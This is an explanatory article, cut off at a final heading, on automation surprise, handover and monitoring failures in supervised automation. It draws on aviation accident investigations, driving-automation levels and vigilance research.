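# Automation surprise and the handover problem in capable systems that still need human supervision

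## What do automation surprise, handover and the transition period mean?

Automation surprise and the handover problem arise when a machine does nearly all of a job but a person must still supervise it. Psychologists and engineers first studied these problems in aircraft cockpits and industrial control rooms. Drivers of partly automated cars and people who oversee AI systems now face the same problems. A flight in 1985 illustrates them.

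On 19 February that year, China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747 carrying 274 people from Taipei to Los Angeles, had been flying for almost ten hours, nearly all of them on autopilot. At 41,000 feet over the Pacific, the outer engine on the right wing stopped responding. The uneven thrust pulled the aircraft to the right, and the autopilot held it level by turning the control wheel further and further to the left. The autopilot could not move the rudder, which a pilot would have used. The captain left the autopilot on and watched his falling airspeed. When he switched it off, 3 minutes and 40 seconds after the trouble began, the aircraft had rolled more than 45 degrees to the right. It fell out of control through cloud until he recovered it at about 9,500 feet. Two people were seriously injured.

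The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the captain had failed to monitor his instruments and relied too heavily on the autopilot. The NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) states that the autopilot "effectively masked the approaching onset of the loss of control". The engine failure alone did not put the aircraft in danger. The same engine had lost thrust on two earlier flights, and both crews dealt with it and flew on to their destinations.

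An automation surprise occurs when an automated system does something its supervisor did not expect, or fails to do something the supervisor expected. A handover is the passing of control from the system to the person ("takeover" is the person's side of the same event). In an announced handover, the system detects that it has reached its limit and signals the person to take control. Flight 006 had no announced handover. Apart from the falling airspeed, the only sign that the situation was worsening was the angle of the control wheel, which the captain was not holding and did not routinely check.

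A silent failure is one that the system does not recognise or report, so a person must notice it unaided. It can develop slowly, as it did on the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which left Bermuda for Boston in June 1995 with 1,509 people aboard. About 52 minutes out, the antenna cable of the ship's satellite positioning receiver came loose, and the receiver began estimating the ship's position from its last known course and speed. According to an NTSB letter about the accident (1997), nobody had programmed the autopilot to detect that change, so it stopped correcting for wind and current. The ship ran aground near Nantucket, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was, according to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

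The transition period is the stage at which a system handles almost everything but a person must still watch it and be able to take over. Many car owners are already at this stage. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) steers, brakes and navigates from door to door, but the driver must pay attention throughout in case it encounters something it cannot handle. Tesla counts more than 1.7 million active subscriptions, 67% more than a year earlier, according to KIOS's *Seniors embrace Tesla automated driving technology despite questions about safety* (2026).

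### Supervising a task instead of doing it

For most of that flight the captain's work was supervisory control, in which a person sets goals for an automated system, watches it and intervenes, instead of doing the task by hand. The NTSB investigators wrote that cockpit automation had moved the workload into monitoring without necessarily reducing it, and that people are poor at monitoring.

Someone who does a task by hand learns about its state as a by-product. A pilot hand-flying a 747 with a dead engine feels how much correction the plane needs to stay straight, and feels when it needs more. A supervisor has to know that the same information is worth checking, and then look for it. The investigators thought the captain would probably have noticed the growing imbalance if he had been flying by hand and making the corrections himself.

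Supervision also requires knowledge that manual work did not. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998), which draws on years of research with airline crews, describes the pilot's new role as manager and handler of anomalies. Pilots still had to know how to fly, but now they also had to know how the automation would behave in different situations, while airlines were under pressure to shorten training. Woods and Sarter heard from training managers that the most important thing to learn is "when to click it off".

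### Bainbridge's argument

The classic account of why this role is so hard is Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a five-page paper about industrial plants. Bainbridge, then a psychologist at University College London, observed that designers may see the human operator as unreliable and inefficient, and so automate as much of the work as they can. The operator is left with "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate". Nobody chose these tasks because people are good at them, and often nobody has given much thought to the help a person would need with them.

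The operator is left mostly with monitoring, and with taking over (or calling someone more experienced) when the automatic system fails. Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use. A practised operator brings a process to a new setting smoothly, in a few actions, while an unpractised one overshoots and makes the process swing around the target. A once-skilled operator who has since been watching a machine may now overshoot too, and may be unable to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault or from his own clumsy correction.

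Diagnosis also suffers, because people recall best what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves only by using that knowledge and seeing the results. The operator also needs to know what the process is currently doing, which takes time to work out. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually run plants might come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who must act at once has to decide with very little information. Operators are called on when something has gone wrong, so they need more skill and a lighter workload than average, but are likely to have neither.

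Bainbridge cited research on vigilance to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a written log does not solve the problem either, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. A more basic problem is that the operator cannot check the computer's decisions as it makes them, because the plant's owners installed it to decide faster and take more factors into account than he can. Bainbridge wrote that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task" because he can only judge whether the computer's decisions look acceptable.

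So watching a process does little to prepare a person to run it, and the operator ends up with a job that only someone already in control could do properly. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the most spending on training. She also suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) restate the point about skill in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, writing that unskilled supervisors today would not know what they were looking at or what to look for.

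Bainbridge's argument rests on other people's studies rather than an experiment of her own, and the half-hour limit is a sweeping claim to base on vigilance research from 1950. But she was careful about when the problem arises. If a plant can be shut down simply and cheaply, the automatic system should do so, and nobody has to take over in a hurry. An aircraft in flight can't be shut down this way. Operators who deal with frequent alarms also get plenty of practice, so on her account a system that often needs intervention keeps its supervisor better prepared than one that seldom does.

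### Four problems that people run together

In 2026 Kyle Shanahan, head coach of the San Francisco 49ers, bent down in his moving Tesla to pick up his phone. He had used its automated driving for years and assumed it was steering, but it was not switched on, and the car veered into the oncoming lane. Carscoops' *Self-Driving Tech Was Supposed To Be Safer* (2026) presented this as an example of automation complacency, which means checking a system less than its possible failures warrant because it has been reliable. But Shanahan was also wrong about what the car was doing, which is a separate problem. An unmistakable sign that the system is off would help with that false belief, while a camera that triggers an alert when the driver looks away would help with complacency.

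It is worth keeping four problems apart.

Automation surprise occurs when what the supervisor thinks the system is doing no longer matches what it is actually doing. Woods and Sarter found it most likely when the system acts without an immediate instruction, the user has gaps in their understanding of it, and it gives weak feedback. Mode errors, in which a person takes an action that would be right in a different operating mode, are a common trigger. Attentive, skilled people can still be surprised. Hollnagel and Dekker give the example of the Boeing 737 MAX, which had software that could force the nose down. Nobody had told the pilots about this software, and watching the instruments more closely would not have revealed it. The remedies are clearer feedback and teaching people how the system works.

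Supervisors stop paying attention because the system is reliable and watching it is dull. Better teaching does little to prevent this, since a driver can know that a car makes mistakes and still lose focus. Designers try alarms, cameras that track the driver's gaze, and ways of giving the supervisor something real to do.

A supervisor can lose situation awareness while concentrating hard, though the loss is easy to mistake for inattention. Situation awareness means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. A supervisor who has lost it because the system has been doing the work is out of the loop. The NTSB considered whether boredom and fatigue had dulled the captain of Flight 006, for whom it was after two in the morning, and concluded that he had been alert to the situation as it developed. He was focused on the airspeed and did not know how much control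 input the autopilot was applying to keep the wings level. An alarm that monitored his attention would not have gone off. A display of the autopilot's control input might have helped, and so might flying by hand from the start, as his training recommended.

Skill loss develops most slowly, through long disuse, and only practice restores the skill. Flight 006 is a doubtful example, because the captain had more than 15,000 flying hours and had passed a simulator check three months earlier. But the airline's simulator training did not include recovery from extreme attitudes, so he may have needed a skill he had never practised in a 747.

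The four problems make one another more likely. A driver who looks away loses track of the traffic and is then easier to surprise. Accident investigators therefore tend to find several of these problems at once, and fixing one can leave the others in place.

### Who watches at each level of driving automation

The car industry classifies driving automation with a standard called SAE J3016, which runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation everywhere). Three of its levels matter here.

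| Level | Who watches the road | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The driver, at all times | Supervise the car and correct its mistakes, with or without a warning |
| 3 | The system, while it is on and within its set conditions | Stay ready to answer a takeover request; looking away is allowed |
| 4 | The system, within its set conditions | Nothing; if it cannot continue, it brings the car to a safer state, usually a stop |

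A Level 2 driver has to catch failures that the car doesn't announce. A Level 3 car must announce a handover, so it has to detect that it is reaching its limit early enough for someone who was reading to take over. A Level 4 car, such as one of Waymo's driverless taxis, doesn't need a person to take over.

The level numbers describe how the driver and the car divide the work, but are a poor guide to how well the car drives. Tesla's system can drive along a narrow mountain track and stop to let an oncoming vehicle pass, but it is still Level 2 because the driver must watch. A car that drove itself only in slow motorway traffic could be Level 3. So a Level 2 car can improve a great deal without relieving its driver of any duty. The NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems* describes the features in current consumer cars as support for an attentive driver, not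 a replacement for one. When such a car crashes, the driver, not the manufacturer, is usually legally responsible.

### The claim that better can be more dangerous

Bainbridge's argument suggests that improving a Level 2 car could make it more dangerous. Ann Carlson, a former US vehicle-safety regulator who now teaches law at UCLA, said in an interview that appears in Vanguardia's *A medida que las computadoras toman el control de los autos* that the technology becomes more dangerous in some ways as it gets better, unless it is so good that it causes no problems. She added that it is not that good at present. Raffi Krikorian, who once ran Uber's self-driving division, described his own crash in a 2026 essay in *The Atlantic*. His team at Uber had trained people to intervene when a car made a mistake, yet his Tesla crashed while it was driving itself and his hands were on the wheel. He wrote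 that he had slipped into monitoring instead of steering.

One hypothesis is that danger peaks when a system works well enough for people to trust it but still needs their supervision.

Evidence for Carlson's claim can be confused with evidence for a weaker one, that each handover goes worse as the system improves. David Rosenthal makes the weaker claim about cars on his blog, DSHR (2026), arguing that the closer they come to full autonomy, the less driving experience the human has when control comes back. Even if that is true, accidents could still fall because handovers became rare. Carlson's claim also requires the supervisor's performance to decline faster than the system's failures do. Neither Krikorian's crash nor Flight 006 can settle whether this happens, since a single accident doesn't show how many others the same automation prevented. Woods and Sarter, who spent years documenting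 how cockpit automation goes wrong, also credited it with making flying safer, and thought that crews' expertise usually stopped small troubles from growing into accidents.

How dangerous a system seems also depends on what it is compared with. Joan Spalding, an 89-year-old Tesla owner near Denver whom KIOS interviewed, had several minor collisions and then a serious crash before she bought the car, and now she barely touches the wheel. Tesla says its system is up to nine times safer than human driving, but Bryan Reimer, who studies drivers and technology at MIT, says the company releases too little data for anyone to check. If the hypothesis is right and her car sits exactly at the peak, it would be more dangerous than a clumsier system that kept her alert or a later one that needed no watching, but it might still be safer than Spalding driving herself.

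## How does an automated system surprise the person supervising it?

Earl Wiener, who studied airline crews for NASA in the 1980s, summed up pilots' reactions to their newly computerised cockpits in three questions: "What is it doing?", "Why did it do that?" and "What will it do next?" In his survey of Boeing 757 pilots, about 55% of those with more than a year on the aircraft agreed that the automation still surprised them, and about 20% agreed that it had modes and features they did not understand. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, followed up Wiener's result and tried to identify the surprises.

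In 1997 Woods and Sarter wrote a handbook chapter with Charles Billings, *Automation Surprises*, and later researchers built on its definition. On their account, which Woods and Sarter summarised a year later, the crew expect something different from what the system is set up to do well before anyone feels surprised. They usually discover the mismatch when the aircraft does something odd, such as flying past the point where it should have begun to descend, rather than from their displays. By then they have lost some of the time they need to recover.

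### Modes that change without a command

Most of this research concerns the flight management system, the computer that flies an airliner along a planned route. Pilots can type in a whole flight path for the computer to follow, or dial a single target, such as an altitude or a heading, into a panel. Each way of using the system is a mode, which determines what the system controls and which target it aims for. Sarter and Woods counted at least five ways to make the aircraft change altitude.

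Psychologists first described mode errors in simple devices such as word processors, where nothing happens until the user presses a key, so a person has to act to make an error. An aircraft's flight management system can also change mode by itself, because the aircraft has reached a target or because the computer is protecting it from an unsafe speed. A pilot who misses the change can then make a mode error by doing nothing. For example, if a pilot commands a climb at a fixed rate that is so steep that the airspeed drops too far, the system switches to another mode, and the rate of climb may change sharply although nobody has touched anything.

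A wrong setting in an aircraft's computer can also have no effect for hours, until the aircraft reaches the part of the flight where it matters. People who give AI agents long tasks can face the same delay.

The cockpit shows which modes are active as short abbreviations on several displays, and the pilot has to work out what they imply together. Sarter and Woods describe one aircraft in which pilots entered either a rate of descent or an angle of descent in the same window. A rate of 2,500 feet per minute and an angle of 2.5 degrees looked almost identical there, so pilots had to check a separate indication to know which one they had entered.

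These factors combined in a crash at Bangalore in 1990. The aircraft was in a mode called "open descent", in which the engines idle, the aircraft keeps its speed by descending, and the computer ignores any altitude limits the crew have programmed. One of the three ways to enter this mode was to select a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of the previously selected one. Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot did not realise he was that close, so he had no reason to expect or look for a mode change. The crew discovered the aircraft was in open descent ten seconds before impact, with the engines at idle.

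### What pilots knew and what they could use

Sarter and Woods sent 887 Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline a questionnaire about surprises in ordinary flying, and 135 replied. Their ratings were much like those in Wiener's survey, but the pilots also described what had happened to them. The largest group of reports involved the modes that manage climbs and descents. Twenty-eight reports concerned mode changes that the pilot had not commanded.

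In one case, air traffic control told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000. The pilots complied but did not update the cruise altitude in the computer. At the point where the descent should have begun, the aircraft stayed level and slowed from 280 knots to 190 while the pilots tried to work out why. Once they started the descent, the computer put the aircraft into a dive of 6,000 feet per minute to return to the planned path, and the speed rose to the aircraft's limit.

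Low response rates make such a survey a poor guide to how common the problems are, because pilots who have had them may be more likely to reply. So Sarter and Woods also watched ten crews learning to fly the 737-300. The pilots picked up the standard procedures quickly. But a pilot who could describe what the automatic throttle does in a normal take-off might be unable to apply that knowledge to an aborted one. Psychologists call this inert knowledge, meaning that a person can state a fact but does not use it when it is needed.

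The two researchers then built a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco around the weak points they had found. Twenty pilots flew it, 14 with airline experience on the 737-300 and six near the end of their training. Just before take-off, an instructor asked each pilot how he would abort it at 40 knots. The pilot must disconnect the automatic throttle as well as pull the thrust levers back, because below 64 knots it will otherwise push them forward again. Sixteen of the 20 left out that step, and one of the four who included it thought it was standard procedure and did not know its purpose.

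Near the end of the flight, the experimenters cut off the radio signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway. The guidance marks disappeared from a display the pilots were looking at, and some pilots took several minutes to notice. When asked how to leave the automatic approach mode quickly, seven pilots knew no way to do it, and another seven suggested at least one method that would not have worked.

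Sarter and Woods chose these tasks because they expected pilots to find them hard, so the failure rates are weak evidence about everyday flying. Describing an aborted take-off is also easier in some ways, and harder in others, than carrying one out. But the study does show that experienced pilots could have large gaps in their knowledge without knowing it. One said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." Pilots relied on a few familiar methods and rarely met the situations that would have exposed the gaps.

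### Wrong model or wrong information

A supervisor can be surprised because they misunderstand how the system works or because they are mistaken about its current state. Trippe and Mauro (2015), in *Understanding Automation Surprise*, attribute surprise either to an error in the pilot's mental model of how the automation behaves or to wrong information applied to a correct model. Better training could correct the model, but it would do less for a pilot whose display gives no sign that a setting has changed.

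Football coach Kyle Shanahan's crash in Palo Alto, California, seems to be a case of wrong information. He bent down for his phone thinking his Tesla's automated driving was on, when it was off. He may still have understood what the system did when it was on. The crash left him with fractures and a concussion, according to Vanguardia.

Trippe and Mauro searched a US database of voluntary incident reports from 2012 airline flights and found 234 in which the automation had surprised the crew. In 64% of them, the aircraft's speed or position had changed substantially before the crew noticed. More than half of the surprises came during arrival and approach, when pilots are busy and controllers often change their instructions.

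The cause of the surprise was traceable in 213 cases. Pilots' errors in operating the automation set off 66% of these surprises, and faults in the automation or another aircraft system set off 24%. In 73 of the 140 cases of pilot error, the trigger for the error was an instruction from air traffic control that the pilots were trying to carry out. Fewer late changes of instruction might therefore prevent some surprises without any change to the pilots or the aircraft.

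The reports also show that crews often use automation to recover from a surprise, which complicates the advice that the main thing is to know when to switch it off. In the 200 cases where Trippe and Mauro could compare the automation in use before and after the surprise, crews went back to manual control in 45%. In the rest they used automation to recover, often at the same level as before. Some surprises begin with the automation switching itself off, as on Air France Flight 447 in 2009, and the crew then have to fly manually.

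Experience may not correct a supervisor's faulty mental model of an automated system. In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked airline pilots to explain why properly working automation had behaved unexpectedly in several short scenarios, and analysed 178 questionnaires. In the easiest scenario, the aircraft turned too late and overshot the line to the runway, and 83% of the pilots gave only sound explanations. That fell to 21% in the hardest scenario, where the computer failed to meet an altitude restriction during a descent. Flying hours, rank and years of experience did not predict which pilots did well.

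The researchers explain that a pilot flying by hand can overshoot a turn for the same reasons as a computer, so he can use his own flying experience to understand the computer's overshoot. He can't do this with a computed descent, because nothing in manual flight corresponds to the hidden calculations behind it.

### How often it happens, and a dispute about the cause

Surprises are common in airline flying and usually harmless. *Automation surprise* (De Boer and Hurts, 2017) surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots and estimated that each had about three a year. Fewer than 10% of these put the aircraft into an undesired state, and one led to damage. Less experienced pilots had more surprises, as did pilots using more complex modes or working more than eight hours.

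De Boer and Dekker (2017), in *Models of Automation Surprise*, used the same survey to challenge a different explanation, which Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey had put forward in 2010. In that account, surprises result from complacency and too much trust. De Boer and Dekker reasoned that if this explained surprises, a surprise should shake the pilot's trust, someone or something else should often have to point the problem out, and pilots should blame excessive trust. On their reading, all three predictions failed:

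- 59% of the 180 pilots who described a surprise said that their trust had not changed at all, and only 9% reported a large drop.
- 89% of those who answered the question had noticed the problem themselves. An alarm alerted 7%, and a colleague 5%.
- 63% blamed a system malfunction, while 38 pilots mentioned too much trust or complacency.

De Boer and Dekker concluded, much as Sarter and Woods had, that surprises come mostly from the complexity of the system and gaps in pilots' understanding of it. They may be right, but this evidence is weaker than it looks. Because real malfunctions are rare in certified aircraft, De Boer and Dekker took "system malfunction" as a sign that the pilot had misunderstood a working system. The pilots did not say they had misunderstood it, and Trippe and Mauro traced about a quarter of their own cases to equipment.

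The paper also gives the 38 mentions of excessive trust as 12%, which is their share of all 315 reasons that pilots selected. They make up 21% of the 180 surprises, the total the paper uses for malfunctions. Most respondents had noticed their problem, which is to be expected because pilots could not describe a problem in the survey if they never noticed it. In Trippe and Mauro's reports, air traffic controllers spotted the problem before the crew or at the same time in 20% of cases, and they were first in 63% of the cases where an aircraft strayed off course.

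A 2013 report for the Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator, supports part of each account. De Boer and Dekker quote its finding about errors with flight management systems: "it has not been possible to mitigate them completely through training". But Roger Cox writes in *Automation exceptions and flight path management* that the working group behind the report also found that pilots sometimes relied too much on automation and might be reluctant to intervene. Cox helped investigate the crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214, where both accounts seem to apply.

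### Asiana 214, mode by mode

On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 from Seoul was approaching San Francisco in clear weather. A captain still training on the 777 was flying, with an instructor beside him and a third pilot watching from behind. Five nautical miles from the runway, the plane was about 400 feet too high.

The table covers the last minute and a half of the flight. It draws on the NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014), the investigation's detailed timeline in Albright's *Case Study Asiana Airlines 214*, and Cox's account. The autothrottle sets engine thrust, and the flight director is a display that shows the pilot how to steer.

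| Time and height | What the pilots did | What the automation did | What the pilots believed or intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:26:26, about 1,500 ft | The trainee selected "flight level change", a mode that takes the aircraft to the altitude on the control panel | It added thrust and began to climb, because the panel read 3,000 ft | He wanted to descend faster, and had apparently forgotten the 3,000 ft setting, which was there in case they had to abandon the landing |
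| 11:26:29 to 11:26:33 | He switched off the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle | The autothrottle went into "hold" mode and stopped controlling speed. HOLD appeared in green on the displays | He thought the autothrottle would go back to controlling speed. None of the three noticed the new mode |
| 11:26:43, about 1,200 ft | The crew switched off one flight director and left the other on | The autothrottle stayed in hold. With both off at once, it would have kept the speed at 137 knots | The instructor was loosely following an informal airline routine: both off, then one back on |
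| 11:27:15, 500 ft | They left the levers at idle | Speed fell through 137 knots. The feature that wakes the autothrottle at low speed does not work in hold | All three thought the autothrottle would engage by itself. At about 200 ft the instructor wondered whether it was working |
| 11:27:43, under 100 ft | The instructor pushed the levers forward | The autothrottle left hold mode about two seconds later | He was trying to abandon the landing, but the aircraft was too low and slow to climb away |

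The aircraft hit the seawall in front of the runway, and three of the 291 passengers died. Nothing in the automation had broken.

The trainee had the wrong information when he selected flight level change, because he had forgotten what altitude was set on the panel. Once the autothrottle was in hold, he had the wrong model of how it worked. He believed it would resume controlling the speed and would guarantee a safe minimum, according to an NTSB investigator quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation. The trainee told investigators that he was "astonished" when it did not hold the speed, according to FlightGlobal.

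Many other 777 pilots had the same misunderstanding. Cox reports that Boeing's manual was unclear about the exception, the airline's training slides left it out, and the simulator exercise showed the low-speed feature working but not when it would fail to work. One instructor had run into the exception several times and taught it to his students, including the pilot who crashed. So the pilot had probably heard about the exception but could not use that knowledge, much like the pilots in Sarter and Woods's simulator.

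The crew's wrong mental model of the automation only partly explains the accident. After the speed fell below 137 knots, nobody moved the thrust levers for 28 seconds, although the runway was in full view and the lights beside it showed that the aircraft was getting too low. Cox found this hard to understand, and writes that the aircraft would have landed safely if any of the three pilots had pushed the levers forward at 500 feet. The NTSB attributed the poor monitoring to expectation, workload, fatigue and reliance on automation. James Albright, who writes accident case studies for pilots, doubts that over-reliance was the problem. He puts more weight on the trainee's seniority, which may have made his colleagues slow to speak up, and on the crew's weakness at visual approaches and poor understanding of the autothrottle.

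### The 737 MAX

The Asiana pilots knew their aircraft had an autothrottle, but the crew of Lion Air Flight 610, which crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, did not know their 737 MAX had a system called MCAS. This software could push the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. In *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, Barshi, Degani and colleagues describe how not knowing about MCAS affected the pilots' ability to predict what the aircraft would do.

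Automatic systems other than MCAS can also move a 737's tail by mistake, and pilots have a natural defence. If the nose is going down, they pull back on the control column, and a switch under the cockpit floor stops the motor that is moving the tail. Boeing designed MCAS to act while the pilot was pulling back, so the switch did nothing while MCAS was active. Whether pulling back stopped the movement therefore depended on which program was causing it, and the crew could not see which one it was.

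A faulty sensor had been setting off warnings since take-off, and the captain's control column was shaking continuously. When the crew raised the wing flaps, a normal step after take-off, they unknowingly armed MCAS. It pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and each time the captain corrected it with a thumb switch. He never mentioned this. He then handed control to the first officer, who may not have known about these corrections. The first officer did not correct enough, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

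Telling the pilots about MCAS may not have been enough. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which crashed in March 2019, supposedly knew about the system and how to disable it. Barshi and colleagues point out that on the Lion Air flight, the confusion began before MCAS activated, with a set of alarms that left the crew to work out which side's instruments were right.

### Searching for surprises in advance

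Designers can look for some of these traps before anyone flies the aircraft. John Rushby, and separately Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann, developed ways to do this around 2000. They describe both the machine and the user's understanding of it as sets of states with rules for moving between them. A computer runs the two descriptions side by side through every possible sequence of events and looks for points where they differ.

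In an example loosely based on one of Mauro and colleagues' scenarios, an aircraft is climbing to an altitude the pilot has set. As it gets close, the autopilot enters a "capture" mode and begins to level off. The rules in this example are simplified and are not those of any real aircraft, and each new altitude setting is higher than the aircraft's current altitude.

```
MACHINE
CLIMB       -- near set altitude -->  CAPTURE
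CLIMB       -- new altitude set  -->  CLIMB
CAPTURE     -- altitude reached  -->  LEVEL
CAPTURE     -- new altitude set  -->  OPEN CLIMB
LEVEL       -- new altitude set  -->  CLIMB
OPEN CLIMB  -- any event         -->  OPEN CLIMB

PILOT'S MODEL
CLIMBING    -- altitude reached  -->  LEVEL
CLIMBING    -- new altitude set  -->  CLIMBING
LEVEL       -- new altitude set  -->  CLIMBING
```

The pilot's mental model leaves out capture mode, in which the aircraft levels off at the set altitude. He thinks the aircraft climbs to whatever altitude he set last. But setting a new altitude during capture cancels the levelling off, and the aircraft keeps climbing with no altitude at which to stop.

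The machine begins in CLIMB and the pilot's model in CLIMBING. On most flights, the aircraft nears the assigned altitude, captures it and levels off, and the pilot's model reaches LEVEL at the same moment as the machine. He can fly this way for years without finding out that his model is incomplete. But if air traffic control assigns a new altitude during capture and the pilot sets it, the machine moves to OPEN CLIMB while his model stays in CLIMBING. He notices nothing, because the aircraft is climbing as he expects. When it reaches the new altitude, his model moves to LEVEL, but the aircraft keeps climbing.

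The search returns this as the pair OPEN CLIMB and LEVEL, along with the three events that lead to it: near the set altitude, new altitude set, altitude reached. A person could find it by hand in a system this small, but a real autopilot has far too many combinations, so the researchers use a computer.

The designer can then change the machine so that setting a new altitude during capture returns it to CLIMB, which prevents the disagreement. Alternatively, the designer can add a clear warning and teach pilots about capture. This gives pilots a better model, but they have to remember it. In Mauro and colleagues' survey, only about half of the pilots gave consistently sound explanations of the real version of this scenario.

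The method depends on getting the user's model right, and pilots' models differ. It would also miss a lapse like the forgotten 3,000 feet on Flight 214 unless someone thought to include forgetting in the model. It is better suited to the 737's floor switch, because the conflict was in the design itself. One action by the pilot had two possible results, and he couldn't tell which he would get. Barshi and colleagues found the conflict by diagramming a small part of the tail control system. They did this after both crashes, but argue that designers could do it while an aircraft is still in development.

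## Why do people miss the failures of a system that is usually right?

A supervisor can fully understand a system and still not notice when it fails. Psychologists began to study this during the Second World War, because radar operators on anti-submarine patrols were missing echoes on their screens. Norman Mackworth, a psychologist at Cambridge, built a dial whose pointer moved one step every second. Occasionally it moved two steps, and the person watching had to press a key. The double steps came 12 times in each half-hour, from 45 seconds to ten minutes apart.

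Mackworth's *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948) reports that people on a two-hour watch missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour, 26% in the second, and 27% to 28% after that. Psychologists call this decline in detection the vigilance decrement. It is milder than Bainbridge's half-hour limit suggests, since the watchers were still catching almost three quarters of them at the end.

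People may miss these failures because monitoring is hard work, although boredom is the more obvious explanation. In a 40-minute simulation of partly automated driving, drivers got worse at spotting hazards over time, and did worse when the monitoring was more demanding. They also reported high workload and stress, which would be odd if they simply had too little to do. One theory is that watching for rare events uses up a limited supply of attention. Sharpe (2025) argues in *The Sustained Attention Paradox* that no one can sustain attention perfectly, however well trained or motivated. Even if that is true, designers can't use it to predict how many failures a real supervisor will miss.

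### Rare targets

People also miss more targets when targets are rare, regardless of how long they have been watching. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects in cluttered pictures, a task loosely based on airport baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one picture in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

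Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added mammograms with known results to the normal workload of a breast-screening clinic, where cancer is very rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists read the same images in a batch where half the cases had cancer, they missed 12%.

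One reason is that people give up searching sooner when they seldom find anything. They also want more evidence before they say that a target is there, and signal detection theory, the standard mathematical account of such decisions, explains why this can be sensible. Suppose every picture gives the observer a noisy impression of how suspicious it is, and pictures with a target score two standard deviations higher on average. The observer has to choose a score above which to say "yes". If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the best cut-off rises as targets get rarer:

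| Share of pictures with a target | Targets that an ideal observer misses |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16% |
| 10% | 54% |
| 1% | 90% |

So an observer who makes as few errors as possible will miss nine targets in ten when targets are very rare. This assumes that a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the ideal observer in the last row goes back to missing 16% of targets but raises many more false alarms.

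For someone supervising an automated system, the targets are the system's failures. Every improvement to the system makes them rarer.

### Watching an automated system

The best-known experiments on this used a simple flight simulation on a personal computer. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) gave 24 adults three tasks at once: keeping a moving target centred with a joystick, keeping two fuel tanks at the right level, and watching four gauges. Sixteen times in every ten minutes a gauge's pointer drifted away from the centre, and a computer usually detected and corrected it. When it didn't, the person had ten seconds to spot the fault and press a key.

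For half the participants, the computer's reliability stayed constant. It caught 14 of the 16 faults in every ten-minute block for some of them and 9 of the 16 for the others. For the remaining participants, its reliability alternated between those two levels with each block.

The people with changeable automation soon caught more than 80% of the faults the computer missed, while those with constant automation caught only about a third. When the experimenters switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the second group improved but did not catch up. Parasuraman and colleagues explained this with an idea from the psychologist Ellen Langer, that people form a fixed view of a device when they first meet it and stop revising it if the device keeps behaving the same way.

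Among people using automation whose reliability stayed constant, the level of reliability made no detectable difference to how well they monitored it. Those who had to step in seven times in ten minutes did no better than those who had to step in twice. So this work doesn't quite show that people monitor a more reliable system less well, though writers on automation often cite it as evidence of that. The groups were very small, so the study could have missed a real difference, and even the better system missed one fault in eight, which would be intolerable in an aircraft. The researchers suspected that complacency would also limit performance with automation that was at least 99% reliable, but they had not tested this.

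In two experiments with 40 people in all, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) found that people had trouble catching the automation's failures only when they had other tasks to do. When they also had to look after the joystick and the fuel, people whose automation had constant reliability began to catch fewer failures after about 20 minutes than people whose automation varied in reliability. When the gauges were their only task, people caught the failures very efficiently whether the reliability was constant or variable. This may explain why an earlier simulation of air traffic control found no such problem. Its participants used a computer that occasionally failed to flag a conflict between aircraft, and they were no worse at finding those conflicts than people working without one.

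Later experiments used automation closer in reliability to real equipment. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, let the automation fail only once in a half-hour session. People who also had other tasks were more likely to miss the failure, and more of them missed it when it came near the end than near the beginning. Bailey and Scerbo (2007) had people fly a simulated aircraft by hand while watching several displays for faults, and tested whether they would notice a single failure of the automation over three sessions. In an earlier doctoral dissertation on very reliable systems, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*, Bailey (2004) concluded that a complex task and long experience "may severely impair" a person's ability to notice an unexpected state.

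Singh, Tiwari and Singh found the same basic result in a larger group. They tested 120 non-pilots on a similar simulation after 30 or 60 minutes of training with the automation, and constant high reliability again made participants more complacent. But the participants in all these experiments had known the system for a few hours at most and faced no consequences for missing a failure, whereas working pilots have years of practice and good reason to catch failures. The experiments show that reliable automation can reduce monitoring within half an hour, but they are weak evidence of how much it does so in a cockpit, and they do not establish whether accidents become more common.

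### Looking without acting

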